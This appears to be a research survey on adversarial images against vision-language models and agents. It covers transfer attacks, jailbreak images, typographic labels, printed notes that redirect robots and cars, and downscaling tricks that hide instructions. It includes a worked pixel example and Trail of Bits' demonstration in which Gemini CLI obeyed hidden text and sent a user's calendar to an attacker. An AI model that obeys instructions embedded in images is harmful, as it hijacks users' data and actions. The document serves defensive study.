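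With only 100 pairs, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A second set of measurements, apparently with the same settings, gave 58% instead of 76% on GPT-6 Luna and 68% instead of 60% on GPT-6 Astra. The 1,000-pair figures are therefore better estimates. They are lower than the 100-pair figures for all three OpenAI models, but M-Attack-V2 still beat every earlier attack in that comparison.

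A threshold of 0.3 is also lenient. Human annotators listed keywords for each target, and a stricter measure counts how many of them the model's answer matched. On GPT-6.1 Sol, the answer matched at least half of the keywords in 48% of cases and all of them in 16%. Many successful attacks therefore produced answers that matched the target's general subject but not its details.

A more varied set of surrogates makes the attack stronger. When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, and InternVL3-1B, a small open vision-language model, the success rate rose to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 73% on GPT-6 Astra. Smaller changes to the image weaken the attack. At a budget of 4, it succeeded on 57% of pairs with Grok 4.7 but on at most 20% with the OpenAI models and Gemini.

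Newer models are not always harder to mislead. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on all 100 pairs with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, so the GPT-6 models appear harder to mislead than GPT-5. But its success rate on Anthropic's models rose from 67% with Claude 3.7 to 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These comparisons are rough, because a different judge, GPT-4o, scored the older models.

Reasoning about the picture did little to stop the attack either. The attack succeeded on 98% of pairs with o3, an OpenAI model that can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. In one example, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer was still close to the target.

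### How visible the changes are

In one of two studies that Zhao and colleagues ran with human participants, people labelled 25 altered and 25 untouched pictures as "perturbed" or "clean". At a budget of 16, participants caught 42% of the altered pictures and correctly labelled 98% of the untouched ones. At a budget of 8, the figures were 27.4% and 93.1%.

In the other study, participants saw ten pictures from each of four attacks, all at a budget of 16, and had to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 32% of the M-Attack-V2 pictures, compared with 84% for the most visible attack. Since every picture had been altered and participants had to choose exactly half, the 32% only measures how visible M-Attack-V2 is relative to the other three attacks. The 42% is a better estimate of how often people looking for changes will notice them.

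### A stricter test with other attacks

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, ran a comparable test on 1,000 pairs per set of pictures, with the same budget but a stricter threshold of 0.5. They used PRAFAttack, which matches embeddings from the encoders' middle layers as well as their final ones. They also trained a small network, SPARK, on 50,400 pairs of pictures to produce a starting perturbation for the attack, in place of random noise. The table gives the success rates with five surrogate encoders.

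| Closed model | Random start, ImageNet | SPARK start, ImageNet | SPARK start, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.9% | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.1% | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5% | 50.7% | 36.1% |

ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs that SPARK had not trained on. The lower rates there show that the choice of photographs matters as much as the choice of attack.

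The threshold probably explains part of the gap between 36.8% here and the 52% to 61% that Zhao and colleagues found on the same model. Under the scoring instructions that Shahgir and colleagues print, two descriptions that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are related but not highly similar. Success rates also depend on the judge. When a second judge scored the same answers from six open models, the average success rate rose from 72.6% to 82.4%. A difference of ten points between two studies is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better. In both studies, OpenAI's models were the hardest to mislead.

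SPARK also reduces the computation an attack needs. Used alone, with four passes through the network and no gradients, it needed about 150 times less than 300 steps of PRAFAttack with three encoders. It succeeded on 53.4% of pairs on the six open models, but its success rate fell to 40.8% on categories missing from its training data and to 19.9% on ObjectNet. Reducing computation matters to people who want to protect pictures as well as to attackers. Shahgir and colleagues suggest using such perturbations to stop models from solving CAPTCHAs or collecting images in bulk, where nobody knows in advance which model will process the picture.

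### Images that make a model break its rules

A universal jailbreak image has to do more than a misleading photograph, because the same image must make a model comply with many different harmful requests. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images made to jailbreak some models also work on others. They used more than 40 open models, which combined several image encoders with several language models. For each attack, they adjusted the pixels to make harmful answers more probable across a set of requests. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

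They attacked 30 of the models one at a time. The attack always succeeded on the model the image was computed on, usually in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model was safety-trained. The image had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same encoder or language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacking several models at once did not help images transfer to other models, though it often does between classifiers. They computed images against three groups of eight models, and each image worked on all eight models in its group but on none outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

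The exceptions all involved near-copies of the attacked model:

- **Extra training data.** Some models started from the same encoder, language model and projector weights as the attacked one, but trained on additional data. The image raised their harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.
- **Later versions of one model.** An image computed after one pass through the training data lost its effect as training continued. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
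- **Groups of close relatives.** Images computed on eight near-copies of a model transferred to it almost fully.

One closely related model resisted even the attack developed on eight near-copies. Its developers first trained the projector alone, then trained it together with the language model, whereas for most of the other related models, developers trained both together from the start. This suggests that a jailbreak image's success depends on how a particular projector passes the picture to the language model.

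Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that images give the attacker too much freedom. An image can take many more forms than a short string of tokens, so the attacker can exploit peculiarities of one model, and requiring the image to work on seven more hardly narrows the search. The researchers do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. They had too little computing power to try more elaborate attacks, which might have transferred better.

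### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. An attack can change a network's input or its internal representation, which is the set of numbers the network computes from that input. They argue that changes to the input can carry over between networks, while changes to the representation carry over only if the two networks arrange their representations similarly.

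They prove this for a simple case. The first network turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and takes a weighted sum, w · φ(x). The second network transforms the same list with an invertible matrix, so that it holds Q⁻¹φ(x), and uses the weights Qᵀw. The two transformations cancel:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

Both networks therefore give the same output for every input, including altered ones, and any attack on the input does exactly the same harm to both. Now suppose the attacker adds the same perturbation δ to the internal numbers of each network. The outputs change by

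first network: w · δ

second network: w · Qδ.

The two networks' outputs are equal only if the transformation leaves the effect of δ unchanged. For example, suppose each network holds two internal numbers. The first network outputs its first number, while the second stores the same numbers in reverse order and outputs its second. Adding 1 to the first number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second network's output.

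For large networks, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and choose the δ that does the most harm to the first network for its size. The share of the harm that carries over is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. In H dimensions, its average size is about

√(2 / (πH)),

which for H = 4,096 is √(2 / 12,868) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have internal lists of this length. Half the time the effect also has the wrong sign, so the perturbation pushes the second network's output the opposite way. The chance that more than 10% of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

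Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Separately trained networks also compute different functions, so even attacks on the input transfer imperfectly between them.

### Testing the explanation on real models

The first experiment used ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Gupta and colleagues computed a single perturbation to make a network classify 20 pictures of one category as another. When they added it to the pixels, it worked about as well on new networks as on those it was computed on, or slightly less well. When they instead perturbed values inside the network, the attack succeeded on the networks it was computed on but much less often on others. Perturbations in the first layer transferred best, possibly because separately trained networks differ least there.

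The attacks on language models used 80 adjustable embeddings, optimised and placed before a harmful request. An attack that worked on one model almost always failed on separately developed models with embeddings of the same length. Attacks did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model, made by training it further on three data sets. The attacks varied a good deal between random starts, which weakens the evidence, but the contrast between related and unrelated models was consistent.

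The researchers then compared the models' internal representations. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 for separately developed models. A second measure, centred kernel alignment, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. It ignores rotations, so two models can score highly while storing similar information in different directions. According to the proof, an attack on the representation should fail in exactly this case.

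They attacked vision-language models through the text. They took 16 models from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used, computed strings on two at a time, and tested the strings on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher on models that shared a language model with the attacked pair. The result fits their explanation, but also the idea that adversarial images fail to transfer because images give an attack too much freedom, since text gives far less. The classifier experiment separates the two explanations better, because both of its attacks could make changes of any size within their limits.

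According to Gupta and colleagues, jailbreak images fail to carry over to other models because of the projector. No two of the models they compared represented the same pictures similarly just after this stage. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the values that enter the language model, the attack carried over. An outsider can't do this to a closed model, because it accepts pictures but not internal values.

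### Changing the description or dictating the behaviour

Gupta and colleagues treat text as the input to a vision-language model and compare a picture to a disturbance of the model's internal representation. Their proof alone doesn't establish this comparison, because pixels are an input too, and any altered picture would affect two vision-language models equally if they computed the same function. M-Attack-V2 uses embeddings to guide its search but changes the pixels, and its images do transfer to closed models.

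The results are consistent with the idea that an attacker can often change what an unknown model recognises in a picture but can seldom control what the model then does. This is an inference, since none of these studies compared the two goals under the same conditions.

Images that make a model misdescribe what they show may transfer because encoders have to distinguish dogs from fruit, whoever trains them. A pattern that several encoders represent as fruit may well have the same effect on another. If the victim's encoder then produces embeddings typical of fruit, the victim's own projector and language model turn them into a description of fruit, as they would for a real photograph, so the attacker doesn't need to know how either part works. A jailbreak image has the harder task of producing embeddings that, after a particular projector has converted them, push a particular language model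 into obeying harmful requests. That would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues saw no benefit from a shared encoder, and why a difference in how the projector was trained was enough to stop transfer.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, describe an attack that goes through a projector and still transfers. They alter a picture to match a target text at the output of the Q-Former, a widely used projector. They use the Q-Former from an early stage of training, when it has learned from captioned pictures but has not yet been adapted to any language model. They report that the altered pictures also work against commercial Gemini and GPT models. The aim is again to change what the picture appears to show, so involving a projector doesn't rule out transfer for this kind of goal.

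But the studies differ in much more than the goal:

| | M-Attack-V2 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Describe a chosen picture | Comply with harmful requests |
| Scope of one image | One source and one target | Many requests |
| Limit on pixel changes | 16 grey levels in the main test | Any pixel value |
| Surrogates | Four image encoders | One or eight complete models |
| Main victims | Closed models from 2026 | Open models available in 2024 |

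Any of these differences, or the quality of the search, might account for part of the gap. AttackVLM succeeded on at most 5% of pairs with the same closed models, so a researcher who had tried only that method might have concluded that misleading descriptions don't transfer either. Random crops and averaging changed the result, and a better search might do the same for jailbreak images.

Some results fall between the two extremes. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which adversarial images made other models' answers more toxic but did not fully jailbreak them. Gupta and colleagues point to transferable images that serve one goal instead of working for every request, and say it is unclear which difference matters most. To settle this, researchers would have to make both kinds of image with the same surrogates, search method and budget, and test them on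 the same closed models.

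## What happens when a model reads words in a picture?

A model that can read may treat words in a picture as evidence of what the picture shows or as an instruction to follow. A label reading "iPod" could lead it to call an apple an iPod. If the label gives an instruction instead, the model could recognise the apple and still follow the instruction. Both kinds of attack work on closed models because the attacker only has to write the words. Images computed to control a model's behaviour have seldom transferred to closed models.

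### The apple and the iPod

OpenAI's CLIP learned to read while training on captioned pictures, probably because the words in a picture help identify its caption. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with noticing this and suggesting attacks that exploit it. The group put handwritten labels on everyday objects and found that the labels often changed CLIP's answer. In the best-known case, described by the news site The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a note reading "iPod". The group called this a typographic attack. OpenAI pointed out that, unlike a computed sticker, it "requires no more technology than pen and paper".

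The attack works through neurons, or single units, in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder. Many respond to one subject in any form. One responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". A comparable neuron in the older classifier Inception v1 responds to photographs of faces but barely to drawings or text.

CLIP scores a label roughly by adding up contributions from such neurons, so anything that activates a neuron also raises the scores of the labels that depend on it. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Dollar signs written over a photograph of a dog activated this neuron enough for CLIP to label the dog a piggy bank.

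Goh and colleagues measured how often this works by writing a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7 to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of the photographs as "waste container", and "shark" made it classify 62.2% as "great white shark". "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases although it names no category, which suggests that CLIP responds to a word's meaning as well as its spelling. The researchers chose words that worked well by inspecting neurons and trying out category names, so an arbitrary word would probably change the classification less often.

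People have a milder form of the same difficulty, called the Stroop effect. They are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a printed word when the word names a different colour. CLIP can't take longer over a hard picture, and it got many pictures of this kind wrong.

### Misleading labels on newer models

For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed hundreds of kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For each of the 1,162 pictures, a model had to choose between the object and the word on the note. The researchers then covered the writing and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

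| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, large version | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

This version of CLIP chose the written word about twice as often as the object, whereas guessing would choose each half the time. Across 99 encoders, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points.

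All three LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row but did better than that encoder alone, and the largest recovered most of the lost accuracy. The embeddings must therefore still contain a good deal of information about the object, which a more capable language model can use. However, larger models don't always resist the attack better. In the Gemma 3 family, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 52.0%, while the 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.1%.

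Offering only two answers also makes the models look worse than they might in use, because neither answer describes the whole picture, such as "a clock next to a note that reads 'taxi'". *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that CLIP classified such pictures considerably better when the label descriptions contained more information.

A misreading can have lasting effects in a robot that stores what it recognises. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that had to find, pick up and deliver an object. They placed stickers with the object's name around the rooms. When CLIP mistook a labelled object for the goal, the robot entered the mistake in its 3D map and kept it there after the sticker was out of view. In some runs it picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

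The researchers could separate the sticker's effect from the robot's own frequent failures in only 59 of 1,199 runs, and the attack succeeded in 67.8% of those 59. They had added CLIP to the robot because its original detector does not respond to written labels. The result applies to robots that rely on an encoder like CLIP to name objects.

### When the model follows the words

A fixed-label classifier can't carry out an instruction because it can only output one of its labels. Writing "trash" on a picture may raise the score of "waste container", but writing an order to send an email can at most lead the classifier to output a wrong label.

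A vision-language model processes an image and the user's words as one sequence, and it cannot reliably tell the user's request from words that happened to be in the photograph. An instruction in a picture is therefore a form of prompt injection, and Jain and colleagues attribute its success to the same instruction-following ability that makes these models useful. The attacker only has to get the picture to a model that can read it and, as with a typed prompt, needs no gradient.

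A model that can read an instruction in a picture may not follow it. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models were asked what a picture of a tiger showed, while text in the picture told them not to describe it. All the models could read the text, but only the larger ones, such as GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA, followed it correctly. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of signs that a wearable device might photograph, also found that larger models were generally more susceptible. The attacks on the 12 models it tested worked best when the user had asked for a judgement or guidance.

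Increasing a language model's size therefore seems to reduce one failure and worsen the other. A larger model is usually better at recognizing an apple despite its label, but it is also better at following instructions written on the label.

### Signs that redirect robots, drones and cars

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested printed notes on models that plan a robot arm's movements. Each model received a command to put a fruit in the blue basket and a photograph of a table with three coloured baskets and a note meant to change the plan. The researchers used 20 notes of four kinds and three wordings of the command. The ranges in the results table show how the success rate varied with the wording.

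| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, such as "Common drop zone" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Order that claims authority | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| All notes and commands together | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The fruit never went to the wrong basket when the note read "Have a nice day!", so the content of the other notes must have caused the errors. Notes written as if they came from an operator, the system or a safety procedure worked best. Notes with a different sorting rule worked only when the operator's command also stated a rule, so a more detailed command gave the attacker more to override.

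In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models read the notes and knowingly deferred to them. The explanations show that the models read the notes, but they are weaker evidence of knowing deference. The models had to name the basket before explaining the choice, and an explanation given afterwards may not reflect what caused the choice. The researchers suspect that Qwen's rate is low because it pays less attention to writing in the scene. If so, a more conspicuous note might work better.

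The percentages come from 1,800 trials per model, but these were 180 cases, each run ten times with the model's randomness set to zero. The experiment also ended with the written plan, so the arm never moved.

A plain sign often fails when the scene clearly calls for a different action. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed a driving model a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, and the model correctly chose to stop. When they changed the sign's colours but not its wording, the model drove on. Their method therefore searches for both the wording and the appearance of a sign, using many pictures of a scene so that the sign will also work in new ones. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but must be able to query the model and know the instructions the system gives it.

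They tried the method on three simulated tasks and on a small robotic car with a real camera. In the simulated tasks, a drone chose a roof to land on, a drone looked for a police car, and a car waited at a crossing. The robotic car should have stopped for a vehicle directly in front of it. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on pictures that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
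|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Car at a crossing | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL2.5, a much smaller open model, often gave the dangerous answer even when there was no sign, so the sign's effect is smaller than the attack's success rate. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is easier to redirect because it is better at reading text.

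The wording of a sign mattered more than its colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded in 25.5% of cases, while signs with poor wording in optimised colours succeeded in 6.3%. Signs with both optimised succeeded in 72.8%. In simulations of whole flights, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign on the dangerous roof diverted it there in 92% of flights.

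These tasks involve both ways of failing. The drone searching for a police car mistook a civilian car for one because it had the police department's name on it. The robotic car's model identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but still directed the car forward because the sign said to proceed. The landing sign falls somewhere in between. Its text described the roof as safe, and GPT-4o treated that as a reason to land there. A model that drives or flies can't simply ignore such text, because real signs also contain information it needs.

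In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more limited attacker, who can't query the deployed system and doesn't know what its user will ask. They chose wording in advance that models read reliably and respond to, and looked for places in the scene where the model was likely to attend. In a small preliminary test, models followed written text more readily when it addressed them by the name in their prompt. Across ten models, the attack succeeded in 70 to 98% of cases in simulation, and in more than 80% with a camera on a real ground vehicle.

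The success rates in these studies range from 5% to 98%, largely because the tasks and signs differ. Samarakoon and colleagues' average includes notes that never worked, whereas the other two groups selected the most effective wording. Samarakoon's and Burbano's groups tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

People near a printed sign can read it too, but an attacker can hide words in a digital image. Many systems shrink large images before passing them to the model, and an attacker can design an image so that the words become visible only after it is shrunk.

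Suppose the software replaces every four pixels in a row with one, using the weights −0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.1. These add up to 1, so an even area keeps its brightness, but the two middle pixels count for far more than the outer ones. The attacker starts with a dark area in which every pixel has the value 20. They leave the pixels that will form the letters unchanged and alter the groups around them:

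| Part of the hidden text | Four original pixels | Their average | Reduced pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Background | 0, 60, 60, 0 | 30 | 72 |

The reduced background pixel has a value of 0.6 × 60 + 0.6 × 60 = 72. At full size, the letters and the background differ by only 10 levels on average, so a person sees a dark area with some fine texture. In the small copy, the difference is 52 levels, so dark letters stand out against a lighter background.

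*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks of this kind on deployed products. In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. The tool shrank the picture, and the shrunken version revealed hidden instructions to the model. The model followed them and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

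Besides the hidden text, the attack on Gemini CLI relied on the tool showing no preview of the reduced picture and on a default Zapier configuration that approved every action without asking the user. Image scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent product. Trail of Bits showed that these attacks are possible but did not measure how often they succeed.

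This attack takes more preparation than writing a sign, because each product may shrink images differently. Trail of Bits first sent test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and identified the shrinking method from the resulting distortions. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) automated part of this work by adjusting each picture according to the target model's responses. This raised the success rate to 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for unadjusted pictures.

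Shrinking a picture can change which words a model reads, even if nobody designed the picture to exploit a particular resizing method. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 pictures that each overlaid two texts, one in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. They tested six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. At 512 by 512 pixels, the models transcribed the outlined text in 80 to 100% of pictures but the shaded text in at most 1%, even when told that there were two layers. At 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines had vanished, and the models read the shaded text in 94 to 100% of pictures.

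Ten human participants read the shaded text 96.3% of the time at the larger size, so the text isn't hidden from people. However, another model checking the full-size image could miss words that appear once the image shrinks.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used a similar effect to hide instructions. They generated 300 pictures of textured scenes, such as woven fabric and dense foliage, in which the texture formed letters. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it in the reduced copy. The average over four closed models depended heavily on the reduced size:

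| Reduced size in pixels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.8% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.9% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.6% |

Many image encoders take pictures of 224 or 336 pixels a side, so this version of the attack rarely works at ordinary sizes. This limit doesn't apply to Trail of Bits' method, which sets individual pixels to suit a known downscaling algorithm and doesn't depend on coarse shapes surviving. The test covered only the models' outputs, so it doesn't show whether a person would overlook the text.

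Zhao and colleagues then placed the pictures on web pages and had AI agents use the pages. The agents noticed the hidden instructions in these pictures more often than in others, but acted on them only about 4% of the time. Whether an agent acts also depends on its tools, its own rules and what else is on the page, so a model will do harm less often than it can read hidden text.

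## What have adversarial images done to agents and driving systems?

In controlled tests, adversarial images have made shopping agents choose the attacker's product, made computer-use agents run the attacker's commands, and taken a test vehicle off its route. Most of the attacks on agents required the target model's weights, and the attack on the test vehicle required access to the model's input. There is much less evidence on how often attackers use such images against real systems.

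An agent is a system that acts directly on a model's output. A web agent typically takes a screenshot, numbers the items it could click, and passes both to a vision-language model. The model might answer that the next step is to click item 21 because it matches the request. Software extracts the command, discards the explanation and performs the click. The agent then takes a new screenshot and repeats the process.

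A person who reads a wrong description in a chat may notice the mistake, but an agent acts on it. If the agent puts the wrong coffee machine in the basket, it can complete every later step correctly and still buy the wrong machine. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this on 1,710 shopping and booking tasks in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. The agent selected the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the difference came from obstacles such as login demands and pages that failed to load, and the agent rarely changed course by itself.

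*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a driving model's inputs also depend heavily on its earlier control actions, so a wrong turn changes what the camera records next. A test on recorded video misses this effect because the recording stays the same whatever the model does.

### Product pictures that redirect shopping agents

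Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, wrote 200 tasks in which a seller or other website user tries to mislead someone else's agent. The attacker could change each pixel value in one picture by up to 16 levels, for example to make the agent add a product to the basket or report the wrong colour or price. Each test started on the page with the altered picture, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never sees it.

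Many agents of the time used a captioner, a small model that describes each picture in words for the main model. Wu and colleagues attacked an open-weight captioner. The agent then pursued the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks with GPT-4V as the main model and 31% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text, so the main model did not act on about two thirds of them.

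Without the open captioner, the attacker had to compute the picture on CLIP encoders and rely on transfer. The success rate fell to 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and to 10% when it received only the screenshot. A product picture is a small part of a page, and the text beside it often describes the real product. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 55% of the time with a 256-pixel picture in a 512-pixel screenshot, and 29% of the time with a 128-pixel picture in a 2,048-pixel screenshot. Adding text about the original picture reduced these rates to 38% and 13%. High success rates on single pictures, such as those in the earlier tests of closed models, may therefore overstate the danger to an agent that reads whole pages.

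Wu and colleagues also tested agents in which a second model checks the finished work and can trigger another attempt. With GPT-4o and the open captioner, adding a checker that was not attacked reduced the attack's success rate from 31% to 25%. When the altered caption also reached the checker, the success rate rose to 36%, because the checker accepted more bad actions and sometimes rejected good ones. Attacking only the checker succeeded in 8% of tasks.

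The order of items on a real page also changes. Suppose an attacker optimises a picture to make the model write "click 3", but the shop then re-sorts its results and the attacker's product moves to number 7. The picture may still produce "click 3", but the agent will now click a competitor's product. When Han and colleagues re-tested an adapted version of Wu's attack on changed pages, it succeeded in at most 5.5% of cases.

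Their own attack rebuilds the page many times during the search, placing the product in different positions among different competitors and updating the target number each time. This applies the idea behind expectation over transformation to page layouts instead of camera angles. They also traced which parts of the model's answer the agent's software uses, and optimised only those. This cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised success from 70.4% to 91.9%, averaged over four agent set-ups.

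The 91.9% success rate applies to page arrangements that the search had already covered. On new arrangements, success was 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points lower, depending on the model and the type of website. In another test, rewording the user's request reduced success from 94.1% to 89.8%. The picture rarely drew a click when the product was irrelevant to the request. Han and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack, and their six models were all open, with at most 34 billion parameters. The results show how badly such agents can fail against a well-informed attacker, but they don't measure the success rate against the leading commercial agents of late 2026.

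Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tried to make agents ignore price. In each of 200 scenarios, an agent chose between a cheap and an expensive product, and the attacker altered the expensive product's image by at most 8 grey levels. Two open agents chose the expensive product in 82% and 79% of cases, compared with 4% without an attack. Images altered using two open models also worked on closed models, in 41% of cases on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

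These are the best transfer results among the agent studies, but the test was easy for the attacker. The agent made a single choice between two products, and the attacker knew where the target would appear on the screen. The three closed models also date from 2024. In some explanations, the agents acknowledged the price and then called the product a basic option or a better-value package. Qian and Kang treat these explanations as rationalisations after the fact.

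### Patches on the desktop

A computer-use agent can open programs, type and run code, so a successful attack can do more harm than making it buy the wrong product. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) placed patches in a desktop background and in a social media image. They optimised the patches to make an agent built on the open model Llama 3.2 Vision write an exact command of 33 or 52 tokens. One command exhausted the computer's memory and the other opened a pornographic website.

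A patch computed for one request and one screen always worked on that pair, but it worked less reliably with new requests and never on a new screen. Optimising each patch over 12 requests and 12 screens together took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. With these patches, the agent wrote the exact command on new requests and new screens every time if it always chose the most likely token, and 75 to 90% of the time if it sampled tokens at random.

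The patches also kept working after some changes to the rest of the agent. When the researchers replaced the software that finds buttons and text on the screen, success fell to between 40% and 98% when the model was set to choose the most likely token. Agents that reached the social media page after several steps of ordinary work still followed the patch in 42 to 67% of cases on new screens. Changing the model was a much bigger obstacle. A patch optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision worked on all three but failed on a fourth.

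| Study | What the attacker had to know | What the attacker altered | Changed layout | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Weights of the captioner, or of CLIP | One picture, under 5% of the page | At most 5.5% in the later re-test | 10–19% on GPT-4o, using CLIP |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Weights of the agent's model | A patch, about a seventh of the screen | 75–100% after training on many screens | Failed |
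| Qian and Kang | Weights of similar models, and the layout | One product picture | Layout assumed known | 35–41% on closed models |
| Han and colleagues | Weights of the agent's model, and its code | One picture | 61–95% | 81–94% on close relatives, 5–24% on others |

Training a patch on many layouts largely keeps it working when the page changes, but no comparable method makes it work on an unknown model. Aichberger and colleagues argue that a patch that rarely works could still do damage, because an attacker can spread copies widely. In their example, if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, one success in a million would compromise hundreds of systems. This assumes that the agents see the patch and that enough of them run a model it works on.

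Visible distractions transfer between models much more easily. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes an attack that adds harmless-looking icons to screenshots, without pixel-level optimisation. The attack misdirected 19 models from eight families, and icons chosen using one model worked almost as well on others. The attacker must be able to place extra icons on the screen, which a seller who controls only a product picture can't do.

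### Roadside patches and altered camera feeds

Much of the evidence on driving comes from simulation. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, a car approached a pedestrian on a crossing, with an adversarial patch on a bus shelter. In the other, the car drove beside a concrete barrier, with a patch on a billboard. The attacker didn't need the models' weights but had to send about 6,000 queries for each patch.

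The models recommended the attacker's action, such as accelerating towards the pedestrian, in 73.5 to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3% without an attack. The wrong advice typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, or more than three seconds, so ignoring a single odd frame would not have helped. The frame counts are only approximate, however. At the stated 85 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible in about 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for about seven frames at half-second intervals, but the method describes 8 to 12.

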